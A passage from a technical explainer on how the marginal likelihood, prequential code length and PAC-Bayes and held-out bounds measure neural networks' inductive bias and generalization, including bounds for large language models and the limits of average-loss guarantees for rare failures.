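
The sum on the right is the *prequential score*, a name the statistician Philip Dawid coined from "predictive sequential". Computing the score requires only the learner's successive predictions, not its prior.

In the table, two learners each predict four observations in turn. The last two columns give each probability p in bits, −log₂ p, where lower is better.

| Observation | Probability from A | Probability from B | Bits for A | Bits for B |
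|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.32 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.07 |
| All four | 0.216 | 0.119 | 2.21 | 3.07 |

A's evidence is about 1.8 times B's, although B predicted the last observation better. If A and B kept assigning probabilities of 0.9 and 0.95 to each outcome, B would need twelve more observations to overtake A.

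### Fit of the prior or quality of the trained model

Which learner is better depends on the purpose of the comparison. The total over all four observations measures how well each learner's prior fitted the data. The last row before the total is a better guide to how the trained learners will do on a fifth observation. Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that researchers often use the evidence to predict how trained learners will do on new data, when it is suited only to measuring how well the prior fitted the data.

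Their example of the first purpose is the irregular orbit of Mercury. An undiscovered planet could have explained it, but could also have explained many orbits that Mercury doesn't have. General relativity allowed very few other orbits, so it gave the observed one a much higher probability. Probabilities must add up to one, so a theory that could explain many datasets can't give each of them a high probability. The evidence therefore favours simple hypotheses without any added penalty for complexity. This comparison takes the theories as fixed and doesn't measure how well each would predict after some of its parameters were adjusted.

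With neural networks, people usually do want to know that. A vague prior may give the first few observations low probabilities and then learn quickly, as B did. Its evidence catches up with its rival's only if it then predicts better than the rival for long enough.

### Cross-validation and the early terms

Most machine-learning researchers compare models by *cross-validation*: they hold out some of the data, train on the rest, score the predictions on the held-out part, and repeat with other splits. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, prove that the evidence is a sum of such scores. Let S(p) be the average log probability of a held-out point when p of the n points are held out, taken over every possible choice of the p points. Then

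log P(D) = S(1) + S(2) + … + S(n)

A Bayesian's total log probability doesn't depend on the order of the data, so one can average it over all orders. In a random order, the prediction at position i uses a random set of i − 1 other points, as in cross-validation with n − i + 1 points held out. Ordinary cross-validation fixes the number of held-out points, so it measures prediction at only one stage of learning, while the evidence weights all stages equally. Fong and Holmes also show that, within a broad class of scoring rules, only the log probability gives a Bayesian learner the same total in every order.

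The last term, S(n), uses no training data and depends only on the prior. Fong and Holmes point out that 10% of the terms come from predictions based on, on average, less than 5% of the data. They suggest leaving such terms out by starting the score after a preparatory phase, such as the first 10% or 50% of the data.

Fong and Holmes tested this on 100 noisy points from a straight line, comparing a constant, a line and a quadratic curve. Each coefficient except the constant had a bell-curve prior centred on zero. The scores below are in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits), and higher is better. They rescaled the scores that used preparatory training to make them comparable in size to the evidence.

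| Variance of the prior | Score | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evidence | −158.82 | −156.26 | −157.80 |
| 1 | After 10% of the data | −153.80 | −150.77 | −151.90 |
| 10,000 | Evidence | −158.82 | −160.81 | −166.93 |
| 10,000 | After 10% of the data | −153.80 | −150.91 | −152.30 |

With the wide prior, the evidence is higher for the constant, which is the wrong model. Slopes under that prior are typically about 100 in size, whereas the true slope is 0.5. This mismatch lowers the evidence for the line but not for the constant, which has no slope. Ten data points are enough to correct the slope estimate, so later predictions hardly depend on the prior's width.

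### When the evidence prefers the worse model

Lotfi and colleagues call the score that omits the early terms the *conditional marginal likelihood*. If scoring starts at observation m, it is

log P(yₘ…yₙ | y₁…yₘ₋₁) = Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁), for i from m to n

The conditional marginal likelihood is the evidence of a learner whose prior is the posterior from the first m − 1 observations. It differs slightly from ordinary held-out likelihood because the learner keeps updating as the test points arrive, whereas ordinary training stops before the test.

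One of their examples fits waves to 100 noisy points. The true curve is a sum of waves of nine frequencies, and the higher frequencies tend to be weaker. One model can use all nine frequencies and the other only the lowest three, and both priors give every frequency the same expected strength. After about 50 points, the larger model predicts better. The smaller model still has the higher evidence with 100 points, 53.8 to 28.9, and would keep its lead until there were 297. The larger model scores higher if scoring starts only after the first 85 points.

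A third model uses all nine frequencies, with a prior under which the higher ones are likely to be weaker. It predicts well from the start and has higher evidence than the large model with the flat prior, although the two make nearly identical predictions after 50 points. The large model's lower evidence therefore correctly reflected its bad prior. It would mislead only someone who took it as a forecast of how the trained models would perform.

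Lotfi and colleagues compared 25 neural network architectures for images, with different widths and depths, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories. When the prior on the weights was narrow, architectures with higher estimated evidence tended to have higher test accuracy. As they widened the prior, the correlation turned negative, although the accuracies hardly changed. The conditional version of the evidence correlated positively with accuracy for both narrow and wide priors. The largest convolutional networks were exceptions because they were overconfident, and correcting their confidence improved the match between conditional evidence and accuracy.

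Part of this failure may come from the approximation rather than from the evidence itself. Nobody can compute the exact evidence of such networks, so Lotfi and colleagues used the *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve around one of its peaks. They show how this can fail in a model with one weight w, where the data depend only on sin(w) and the prior is uniform between −α and α. Doubling α halves the prior density but doubles the number of good settings, since sin(w) repeats, so the true evidence stays about the same. The Laplace estimate includes only one peak, so it halves. Networks have the same problem, because reordering their units produces many equivalent peaks. The negative correlations are therefore a good reason not to choose architectures by the Laplace estimate, but a weaker reason to reject the exact evidence.

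The conditional version has its own drawback, because someone has to choose where scoring starts. In the example with learners A and B, B wins if only the last observation counts, but A wins by 0.72 to 0.475 if the last two count. The full score is the natural choice for comparing priors, but when the goal is to choose a model to use after training on n examples, scoring should start near n.

### Prequential scores for trained networks

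Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, applied the prequential score to ordinary neural networks by treating it as the length of a message. Alice has a set of images with their labels, and Bob has only the images. A standard result in information theory says that if both know a probability p for the next label, Alice can send it in about −log₂ p bits. They proceed as follows:

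1. Alice sends the first few labels with no model, which costs log₂ 10 (about 3.3) bits each when there are ten categories.
2. Both train the same network on the labels sent so far, with the same random seed, so that they end up with the same weights.
3. Alice uses this network's predictions to encode the next block of labels.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with the next block.

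Alice doesn't send the weights, because Bob can reproduce them. Sending the 60,000 MNIST labels would take 199,000 bits without a model, but only 4,100 bits with Blier and Ollivier's best network. For CIFAR-10, the total fell from 166,000 bits to 45,300. Sending the weights of a comparable CIFAR-10 network as 32-bit numbers would take over 428 million bits, so the number of bits needed to store the weights directly is a poor measure of how well a network's implicit prior fits the data.

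Memorising random labels does not improve this score, because the network has to predict each label before training on it. Blier and Ollivier also prove that if the labels are random, any code has less than a one in a thousand chance of saving more than 11 bits over the whole dataset.

The score can detect differences between implicit priors that an ordinary test cannot. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL* (2022), Bornschein, Li and Hutter coloured three random handwritten digits red, green and blue and laid them on top of each other. The label was always the red digit. One network received only the red channel, another red and green, and a third all three. After 100,000 examples, the three networks were practically indistinguishable on held-out data, because the larger two had learned to ignore the irrelevant channels. But those two had lost hundreds of nats during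 the first 2,000 or so examples, and the red-only network finished about 300 nats ahead. If these were exact evidence values, the odds in its favour would be about 10¹³⁰ to 1. The implicit priors did differ that much, but the difference would not matter to someone who planned to train on 100,000 examples anyway.

### When the predictor isn't a posterior

A trained network isn't an exact posterior, so its prequential score isn't exactly the evidence of a prior. Even if training sampled the posterior perfectly, a single network would be only one sample, and the identity requires predictions averaged over the whole posterior. Suppose half the posterior gives the next label a probability of 0.99 and the other half gives it 0.01. The average is 0.5, which is a loss of one bit. A single sample has a loss of either 0.01 or 6.64 bits, or about 3.3 on average. Averaging the predictions of several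 separately trained networks would reduce this loss. Bornschein and colleagues used a correction that takes less compute, an adjustable factor that makes the network's probabilities more or less extreme, tuned on labels already scored.

The order of the data can also change the score. In the earlier model with two weights, both with a starting variance of 1, suppose the input (1, 1) has target 2 and the input (1, 0) has target 1. If gradient descent takes equal steps for both weights, the product of the two predicted probability densities, averaged over random starts, is 0.0585 in either order. If the steps for the first weight are four times as large as those for the second, the product is still 0.0585 when (1, 0) comes first, but 0.0385 when (1, 1) does. No fixed prior could have both values as its evidence. Reshuffling the data and scoring again is therefore a simple test of how far a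 real learner is from Bayes' rule, provided the scores are averaged over enough random seeds to separate the effect of order from chance.

The score is still meaningful despite both problems because, as Blier and Ollivier note, any rule for predicting the next label defines a probability for the whole sequence, whether or not it follows Bayes' rule. The score therefore evaluates the entire training setup. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) counts the architecture, the initial weights, the optimiser and its settings, and any data augmentation as parts of the model. It adds that a comparison of very different learners should also penalise each one for the length of its program. Otherwise, a program with all the labels written into it would get a perfect score.

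For the same reason, one can't tell from a difference in scores which component caused it. Blier and Ollivier's best CIFAR-10 network had a much shorter code than a network with the same basic layout but without data augmentation or a rescaling step called batch normalisation. To measure the optimiser's effect, one would have to change only the optimiser.

### How much a network has learned

Blier and Ollivier also suggested that the prequential total minus the final network's loss on the same data is roughly the information that the weights have absorbed. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) proves a version of this claim. It shows that this difference, called prequential regret, is an upper bound on the description length of the trained weights, measured against the distribution of weights that the training algorithm induces on the same inputs.

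*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines a measure of data based on a similar idea. *Epiplexity* is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset, as opposed to the part that the learner still can't predict. A rough estimate is the area between the loss curve and the final loss. Random noise has none because the loss never falls, and very repetitive data have little because the loss falls at once.

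If the last row of the earlier table stands in for the final loss, learner A has an area of 2.21 − 4 × 0.15, or about 1.6 bits, and B has about 2.8. B's area is larger because it had more to learn at the start, so the area isn't a score for priors, and a higher value is not necessarily better. Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity for choosing training data rather than models, and they state that it doesn't guarantee good performance on any particular new task.

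Their work does raise a problem for comparing learners. An ideal observer would extract the same total information from a dataset whatever order the data came in, but language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse. A score therefore measures how well a learner suits the data in the form it received them. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) likewise treats the prequential code length as the information in a dataset relative to one learning algorithm.

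### Experiments that isolate a bias

White and Cotterell (2021) tested this dependence on order in *Examining the Inductive Bias of Neural Language Models with Artificial Languages*. Real languages differ in too many ways at once to show which feature a network learns more easily, so they wrote a small grammar with invented words and six switches, each reversing one kind of word order, such as whether the verb comes before its object. This gave 2⁶ = 64 languages whose sentences differ only in word order.

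They compared transformers, the architecture behind current language models, with LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a sentence one word at a time. For each language and architecture, they trained ten models on 8,000 sentences each and tested them on 1,000 others. They measured *perplexity*, which is 2 to the power of the average number of bits per word. A perplexity of 10 is the uncertainty of a choice among ten equally likely words.

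By the chain rule, a perfect model of each grammar would have the same perplexity on all 64 languages, as long as reordering never made two different sentences identical. Differences beyond chance must therefore come from the learner. The LSTMs had nearly the same perplexity on every language, but the transformers' varied considerably. The transformers' perplexity also didn't track how common each word order is among human languages. They did about as well with object-verb-subject, which is very rare, as with subject-object-verb, the most common order.

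This design isolates a bias better than comparing two architectures on English, because each architecture serves as its own control. But the grammars are tiny, and White and Cotterell scored the models at only one training-set size, so the results would not reveal a preference that 8,000 sentences were enough to override. *Injecting structural hints* (2023) instead gives transformers different structural biases, then trains them on natural language. A bias towards simple, regular patterns helped much less than one towards more complex relationships between words. A bias towards recursion, where structures nest inside one another, helped, but a bias towards pairs of linked words without recursion helped more.

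A different approach is to measure the strength of a bias in bits. *Model-agnostic Measure of Generalization Difficulty* (2023) takes all the hypotheses that fit the training data and finds the fraction that also generalise. The number of bits is minus the logarithm of that fraction. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, make explicit that the answer depends on the distribution p(h) from which the hypotheses come:

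I(ε) = −log₂ (probability that a hypothesis drawn from p(h) has test error of at most ε)

In the three-bit example, one of the four functions that fit the data gets both unseen inputs right. If the four are equally probable, finding it takes log₂ 4 = 2 bits of bias. With the biased posterior, it takes log₂ (19/16), or about 0.25 bits, because the prior already supplies most of the required bias. To measure the bias of a trained network, Boopathy and colleagues substitute its test error for ε.

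For realistic tasks, almost no random hypothesis does as well as a good network, so counting successes won't work. Boopathy and colleagues instead sample hypotheses that fit the training data, fit a standard curve to their test errors, and use the curve's tail to estimate the probability of a much lower error. They report that neural networks encode a large amount of bias compared with other flexible model classes, and that tasks with higher-dimensional inputs need more bias. Few or no samples fall in the tail, so the estimate would be less accurate for very strong biases if the curve had the wrong shape there. Estimates for two networks are comparable only if both use the same p(h).

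### What makes a comparison fair

Both learners should receive the same examples in the same order and be retrained at the same points. Any earlier training should also match. If only one network has already been trained on millions of photographs, the test compares a prior informed by photographs with an uninformed one. That comparison may be useful, but it doesn't show which architecture has the better bias.

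They also need the same amount of computation. Bornschein and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations in each run and compared methods at equal budgets. On CIFAR-100, updating one network continuously gave shorter codes than retraining from scratch at most budgets, but retraining won at the largest ones. The ranking depends on the budget, so the result has to include it.

Tuning can matter as much as architecture. When Bornschein and colleagues ran a random search over training settings on ImageNet, ResNet-50 had a total of 2.21 million nats and the deeper ResNet-101 had 1.97 million (lower is better). Tuning the ResNet-50 by hand reduced its total to 1.93 million. A researcher who had hand-tuned only the smaller network could have concluded that depth was harmful.

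Language models are harder to compare because they predict *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and different models divide text differently. Suppose one model splits a passage of 1,000 characters into 250 tokens and needs 3 bits for each, while another splits it into 200 tokens and needs 3.5 bits for each. The first has the lower perplexity, 8 against 11.3, but it needs 750 bits for the whole passage and the second needs 700, so the second gives the text a higher probability. Comparing bits per character, or total bits for the same text, avoids this problem.

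If test data leak into training, a model can score well by memorizing them. Bornschein and colleagues cite the language model GPT-3, whose developers discovered some of the overlap with its test sets only after training, when retraining would have cost too much. Prequential scoring prevents the simplest form of leakage because it scores each example before the learner trains on it. It doesn't help if the same example appears twice in the sequence or if the learner saw the data during an earlier phase of training.

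Finally, repeatedly selecting models on the same test set can inflate the best score, even if the test set was properly held out. Suppose that 100 models all have a true accuracy of 80% and make independent errors on 1,000 test examples. The best of them will score about 83% by luck. Prequential scores can be corrected simply by treating them as code lengths. Alice must also tell Bob which of the 100 models to use, which adds log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, to her message. Bornschein and colleagues tried 50 settings for each of their three networks on coloured digits. Naming one of 50 takes 3.9 nats, which is negligible next to a lead of 300 nats.

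The correction requires a list of candidates fixed in advance. If researchers keep revising their models in response to the scores, or let an optimiser adjust thousands of settings, there is no short list to correct for. Lotfi and colleagues let a small neural network set the centre of a Gaussian process prior and trained it to maximise the evidence. The resulting prior fitted the training data closely but made poor, overconfident predictions elsewhere. They warn that maximising the conditional version can overfit in the same way, because it still means fitting the withheld points. In such cases, the final comparison needs data that played no part in any earlier choice.

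## What does a good held-out score guarantee?

A held-out score measures how a network did on one set of cases. We need a theorem to infer from that score how often the network will fail on other cases, and the simplest such theorem requires no assumptions about the network's prior or training.

### Three divided by n

Suppose a network fails on an unknown fraction p of cases, and a tester draws n cases independently. The network passes all of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about e^(−np). This is below 5% whenever np is above ln 20, or about 3. So if the network passes every case, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3/n. A thousand tests without a failure bound the rate at 0.3%, but a bound of one in a million takes about three million tests. One failure among the n cases raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

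The 95% describes the testing method. A network with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. To calculate the probability that this particular network's rate is below 3/n, the tester would also need a prior over failure rates. A uniform prior gives about 95%, but a tester with good reason to expect failures would need more tests without a failure to be equally sure.

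The rule assumes that the test cases come from the same source as the cases the network will handle in use, that the tester can recognise a failure, and that nobody used the test to train or choose the network. A developer can still use the test to choose among N networks by adding ln N to the 3, the same correction as for prequential scores. With 100 networks, the developer divides the 5% equally, so that each network has at most a 0.05% chance of misleading them, and the bound becomes ln(100/0.05)/n, or about 7.6/n.

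### The training data as a test

Training also chooses a function because it passes a set of tests, so the same argument applies to the training data. But the bound is weak because there are so many candidates. There are N = 2¹²⁸ functions of seven bits, so ln N is about 89, and after 64 training examples the bound on the error is (89 + 3)/64, or 143%. Theorists call a bound *vacuous* when it is no lower than the error rate of guessing.

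The remedy is to divide the 5% unequally. Let P be a probability distribution over functions, fixed before the data arrive, and allow function f a share of 0.05 · P(f). The shares add up to 5% at most. So with 95% confidence, every function f that fits all m training examples satisfies

error(f) ≤ [ln 1/P(f) + ln 20] / m

*Why Flatness Does and Does Not Correlate with Generalization* (Zhang, Reid and colleagues, 2021) traces this bound to a 1998 paper by David McAllester, who introduced it as a first step towards PAC-Bayes theory. The bound holds for all functions at once, so it applies whichever optimiser found f and whether or not that optimiser samples a posterior.

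The bound depends heavily on the choice of the prior P. In the idealised seven-bit problem, a prior with a simplicity bias of strength 1 gave the true function a probability of 2⁻²⁷, one with strength 0.5 gave it 2⁻⁷⁵, and a uniform prior gave it 2⁻¹²⁸. If a learner finds the true function after 64 independently drawn examples, its actual error is zero in all three cases, but the bounds on that error are 34%, 86% and 143% respectively.

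*Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) compares choosing P to betting on which functions training will find. On average, the bound is lowest when P gives each function the probability that training produces it, averaged over possible datasets. For a Bayesian learner whose prior matches the world, that average is the prior. An accurate description of a network's implicit prior would therefore be the best P for this bound.

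### Why the prior must come before the data

If someone could choose P after training, they could put all of its probability on the trained network. Then ln 1/P(f) would be zero, and the bound would be 3/m for any network that fits its data. For the Inception network that memorised 50,000 random labels, the bound would guarantee an error of at most 0.006%, when its real error was about 90%. The proof fails because whichever function training found would receive the whole 5%, so the shares given to all the functions it could have found would add up to more than 5%.

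A developer can legitimately let data influence the prior P. One way is to write down a list of priors in advance, divide the 5% failure probability among them, and pick the best one afterwards, which adds a few nats to the bound's complexity term. Another is to train P on one part of the data and compute the bound on the rest.

### The PAC-Bayes bound, worked through

The probability of any single function is usually tiny, even when a great many similar functions also fit the data. PAC-Bayes theorems deal with this by bounding the average error of a distribution over trained networks. Valle Pérez and colleagues use a version for learners that fit the training data perfectly and sample from the posterior:

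−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln 1/P(U) + ln(2m/δ)] / (m − 1)

Here ε is the error on new cases, averaged over posterior samples, and m is the number of training examples. The theorem holds with probability 1 − δ, so δ is 0.05 for 95% confidence. U is the set of functions that fit the training data, and P(U) is the probability that a function drawn from the prior is in U. P(U) is also the marginal likelihood of the training labels, which the prequential score adds up one label at a time.

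Suppose m is 10,000 and P(U) is e^(−2,000). The calculation runs as follows:

1. ln 1/P(U) is 2,000.
2. ln(2 × 10,000/0.05) is ln 400,000, or 12.9.
3. Their sum divided by 9,999 is 0.2013.
4. The error is at most 1 − e^(−0.2013), or 18.2%.

Almost all of this comes from the evidence. Spread over 10,000 labels, 2,000 nats is 0.2 nats per label, so the prior's successive predictions gave each correct label a probability of about 82% on average (a geometric mean). The bound is roughly the remaining 18%. If the labels were coin tosses, the expected average under any prior would be at least ln 2 nats per label, and the same formula would give about 50%. The bound can therefore distinguish a network that has learned a pattern from the same network after it has memorised noise, which no measure of the size of the class could do.

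Valle Pérez and colleagues computed the bound for two-class versions of three image datasets, with 10,000 training images each. They estimated P(U) from the Gaussian process that corresponds to each network.

| Dataset | Network | Error on new images | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional | 2.3% | 13.4% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 3.1% | 16.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 7.1% | 17.5% |
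| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 7.0% | 18.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 32.0% | 48.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 34.1% | 51.8% |

The bounds ranked the datasets correctly by difficulty and rose with the true errors when some of the labels were random, so they do well as explanations of why networks generalise. They are weaker as certificates, partly because the last bound is worse than guessing. Another reason is that the theorem covers posterior samples, whereas the errors in the table belong to networks trained by gradient descent. To connect the two, Valle Pérez and colleagues informally assume that gradient descent samples nearly uniformly from the weights that fit the data. They also list the Gaussian process and the method of estimating its marginal likelihood as possible sources of inaccuracy.

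*Generalization bounds for deep learning* weakens the first assumption. Its version of the theorem applies to all but a fraction γ of individual posterior samples, rather than to their average, and adds ln(1/γ) to the numerator. In the worked example, a γ of one in a million raises the bound only from 18.2% to 18.3%. If gradient descent never produces a function more than a thousand times as often as the posterior does, then functions that violate the bound can make up at most 0.1% of its results.

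Only experiments can show whether real training stays within such a factor. In the million-run experiment by Mingard and colleagues, it typically did when the labels were clean, but the match was much worse when 20% of the labels were random.

### Bounds on trained image networks

A different kind of bound is computed from the network that training produced, so it needs no assumptions about the optimiser. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) computed what they believed to be the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with more weights than training examples. They note that bounds based on the VC dimension are vacuous on MNIST once the first layer has 72 units.

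Dziugaite and Roy started from a network that gradient descent had trained on a two-class version of MNIST. They looked for a wide bell curve Q around its weights such that networks drawn from Q still made few training errors. The theorem's bound grows with the *KL divergence*, the average of ln(Q/P) over draws from Q, where P is a prior bell curve. A wide Q overlaps more with P, so the divergence is smaller. Dziugaite and Roy used gradient descent to adjust Q until the bound was as low as possible.

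Their bounds on the test error were between 16% and 22%, depending on the architecture. The bounds hold for any Q, however it was found, so they don't require gradient descent to act like a posterior sampler. But they apply to a stochastic network, which draws fresh weights from Q for each prediction, and not directly to the trained network at the centre of Q. They also count differences between weight settings that compute the same function, which can loosen them. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* proves that the KL divergence between distributions over functions is never larger than the one between the corresponding distributions over weights, and is often much smaller.

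### Why a held-out test is usually tighter

Held-out data gave Dziugaite and Roy bounds of about 3% for the same networks. The reason is visible in the theorem that they used for the held-out test:

KL(test error ‖ true error) ≤ ln(2/δ) / n

The left side is the KL divergence between two coin flips whose probabilities are the two error rates, and it grows as the rates move apart. The PAC-Bayes theorem has the same left side, with the training error in place of the test error. The numerator on its right side is KL(Q‖P) + ln(m/δ), where the first term measures how far the posterior Q is from the prior P. A held-out test doesn't need that term because the network was already fixed when the test data arrived. P can therefore put all its probability on the trained network, which would not be valid with the training data.

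In the worked example, the bound's numerator was about 2,013 nats. For a held-out test at 95% confidence, it is ln 40, or about 3.7 nats. At that confidence, a network that makes 200 errors on 10,000 held-out images has a true error rate of at most about 2.4%.

PAC-Bayes bounds that use the evidence are also loose because it includes the learner's poor early predictions, which a test after training leaves out.

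The training-data bounds leave every example available for training, and they remain valid however much selection takes place, because they already cover every function that anyone might select. Despite these advantages, they have not replaced ordinary testing. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) calls the best current bounds for neural networks "significantly weaker" than estimates from a train/test split.

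### Bounds for language models

Language models raise two further problems. Their loss has no upper limit, since a model may give the correct word a probability close to zero, and successive words in a text aren't independent. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) caps the loss by mixing a small uniform probability into every prediction, and handles the dependence between words by counting whole documents as the data points.

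They took P from a prior based on compression. If a file of C bits can reconstruct the model, then ln 1/P is about C · ln 2, plus a small correction. To keep the file small, they trained GPT-2 models whose weights could differ from their random starting values only in a small number of directions. The loss in the table is in bits per token, averaged within each document.

| | Compressed GPT-2 | Ordinary GPT-2 | Uniform guessing |
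|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed loss | 12.12 | 70.76 | 15.62 |
| Loss on validation data | 10.53 | 4.35 | 15.62 |

The model with a meaningful guarantee is far worse than the ordinary model. Its validation loss corresponds to a perplexity of about 1,500, compared with about 20, and it often wrote ungrammatical text. The ordinary model's guarantee is vacuous because the file storing its 124 million weights is too large.

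Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, obtained non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which writes good text. They did it by counting each token as a data point, using a theorem that allows for dependence between successive tokens. The number of data points matters a great deal. A model with 70 billion weights at two bits each takes up 140 billion bits, or about 97 billion nats. With 1.2 trillion tokens, the size of their larger dataset, the penalty is

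range of the loss × √(97 billion / 2.4 trillion) ≈ 0.2 × range

If the loss can range over 18 bits, this penalty adds 3.6 bits per token. If the data points were 1,000-token documents instead, there would be a thousandth as many, and the penalty would be about 32 times as large. That is 114 bits, which exceeds the loss's entire range, so the bound would guarantee nothing.

This improvement changes what the theorem guarantees. The token-level bound applies when every context in the training data stays fixed and only the next token is drawn again. It therefore covers new continuations of texts the model has seen, but not new texts. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this restriction is less severe than it sounds, because many different tokens could follow most contexts. In a test with GPT-2 models of several sizes, an estimate of the bounded quantity correlated at 97.9% with accuracy on other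 tasks. This is encouraging, but the test covered only one model family, and the theorem does not guarantee the correlation. Lotfi and colleagues also found looser bounds for the chat versions of LLaMA than for the base models, because dialogue training makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound with a theorem that takes account of how much the loss varies. They give a typical calculation for a model trained on 20 tokens per weight and stored at three bits per weight, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens:

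| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| Size of the model, times the loss of a random guess | 1.22 |
| Cost of capping the loss | 0.47 |
| Loss of accuracy from rounding the weights | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The training loss of such a model is around 2 nats, so its guaranteed loss is about 3.8 nats, compared with 11 for random guessing. On the open Pythia models, the bound improved with scale. Larger models lost less accuracy when their weights were rounded, and their losses varied less. The largest part of the bound stayed constant because it depends on the ratio of weights to tokens, which did not change.

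That part may be an overestimate. Finzi and colleagues also measured the information in the weights by the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and found that it grew only with about the square root of model size. For the Pythia models, this measure gave worse bounds than counting rounded weights, but the trend suggests that it would start to give better ones at roughly 20 to 30 billion weights. They say their theorem limits only the token-wise gap and does not directly cover whole sequences or the quality of text the model writes.

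Researchers have since applied the same method to smaller changes. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers models that learn from answers that a program can check. It takes the pre-trained model as given and counts only the description of the later update towards the bound. This is valid as long as the pre-training data didn't contain the examples used for the bound. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) leaves the weights unchanged and bounds the performance of an optimised prompt, and *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) bounds the errors of language models that grade other models' answers. Each of these gives a guarantee for one task, which is less ambitious than explaining pre-training but probably more useful to engineers.

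### When the inputs change

All the bounds so far require the new cases to come from the same source as the old ones, and the token-level bounds even require the same contexts. *From SLT to AIT* (Bushnaq, 2025) derives a bound that makes no assumption about where the inputs come from. It applies to a Bayesian learner that predicts binary labels and has a uniform prior over a finite box of weights.

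Choose any reference setting w* of the weights that would predict the labels well. Let C be minus the base-2 logarithm of the share of the box in which the network's log probabilities match those of w* to within ε bits on every possible input. After N predictions,

learner's expected loss ≤ reference's expected loss + C + Nε

with all three losses and costs in bits, added up over the N predictions. The proof is short. The learner's total loss is minus the logarithm of the evidence, and the evidence averages over the whole box. Weights close to w* in this sense make up a share 2^(−C) of the box, and each of them does almost as well as w* on any inputs whatever. They alone are enough to keep the evidence high.

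In the imaginary device with 64 equally likely settings, 16 settings copy the first bit. If copying is the true rule, C is log₂(64/16), or 2 bits, and ε can be zero. The learner's total loss is then at most 2 bits, even if an opponent chooses the inputs and their order, so at most two predictions can give the correct output a probability of one half or less. If C is instead 1,000 bits and ε is 0.001, the learner loses at most 2,000 bits more than the reference over a million predictions.

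This guarantee holds even when the inputs change, but its assumptions are far from ordinary practice. The learner has to be Bayesian, and earlier experiments show that gradient descent is only approximately Bayesian. The assumption of a uniform prior matters less, since Bushnaq notes that the proof also works for other priors, such as bell curves. The learner also has to see the correct answer after each prediction and update on it. A network whose weights stay fixed after training can make the same mistake on every case of a new kind, and the guarantee does not limit how often this happens.

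No one knows how large C is for a network of realistic size either, and Bushnaq lists estimating it as an open problem. C resembles the volume behind the learning coefficient in singular learning theory, but that volume requires a good match only on average over the training distribution, while C requires a match on every input the network could ever meet. Inputs it will never meet can be left out, which can make C smaller. For example, pictures above a certain brightness can be excluded if nobody will ever show them to an image classifier.

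### What an average conceals

All of these theorems except the 3/n rule bound an average or a total, which can be very low even when a few cases go badly wrong. With the 3/n rule, the tester decides what counts as a failure.

Suppose a language model makes a serious error once in a million cases, giving the right answer a probability of about two in a billion, which is a loss of 20 nats. These errors raise its mean loss by 20/1,000,000, or 0.00002 nats. If the losses on individual cases typically differ from the mean by about 2 nats, the average over a million test cases varies by about 0.002 nats by chance. The effect of the rare error is a hundred times smaller, so the test score is unlikely to reveal it, even though the error would occur about a thousand times in a billion uses.

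Comparing the model with a version known to lack the fault would remove most of the noise, but the test would still have to include a case that triggers the fault. If one case in a million does, a test of 10,000 cases has a 1% chance of including one. Unless the tester can search for rare failures directly, a 95% chance requires three million cases, the value of n at which 3/n equals the failure rate.

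A guaranteed average loss limits how often large losses can occur. If the mean loss is at most 2 nats, then no more than one case in ten can have a loss of 20 nats or more, because those cases alone would otherwise push the mean above 2. With Finzi and colleagues' illustrative mean of 3.8 nats, the limit is about one in five. Limits like these are of little use for ruling out rare disasters.

Training can count heavily against even a rare error for a Bayesian learner, provided the error shows up in the training data. If the data contain ten million cases of the same kind, about ten of them will trigger the fault, and a hypothesis with the fault will lose 200 nats against an otherwise identical one without it. This outweighs any prior preference smaller than e²⁰⁰ to 1. A hypothesis that fails only on inputs absent from the data loses nothing, so it keeps whatever share of the probability the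 prior gave it.

### Equal scores, different networks

If a test in the three-bit problem draws only from the six training inputs, all four surviving functions score 100%, and more tests from the same inputs will never distinguish them.

D'Amour and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, showed that this happens in practice. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training source. They found such procedures in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and clinical risk prediction. Models from the same procedure had nearly the same test scores but behaved differently when conditions changed, for example when image networks had to classify distorted pictures.

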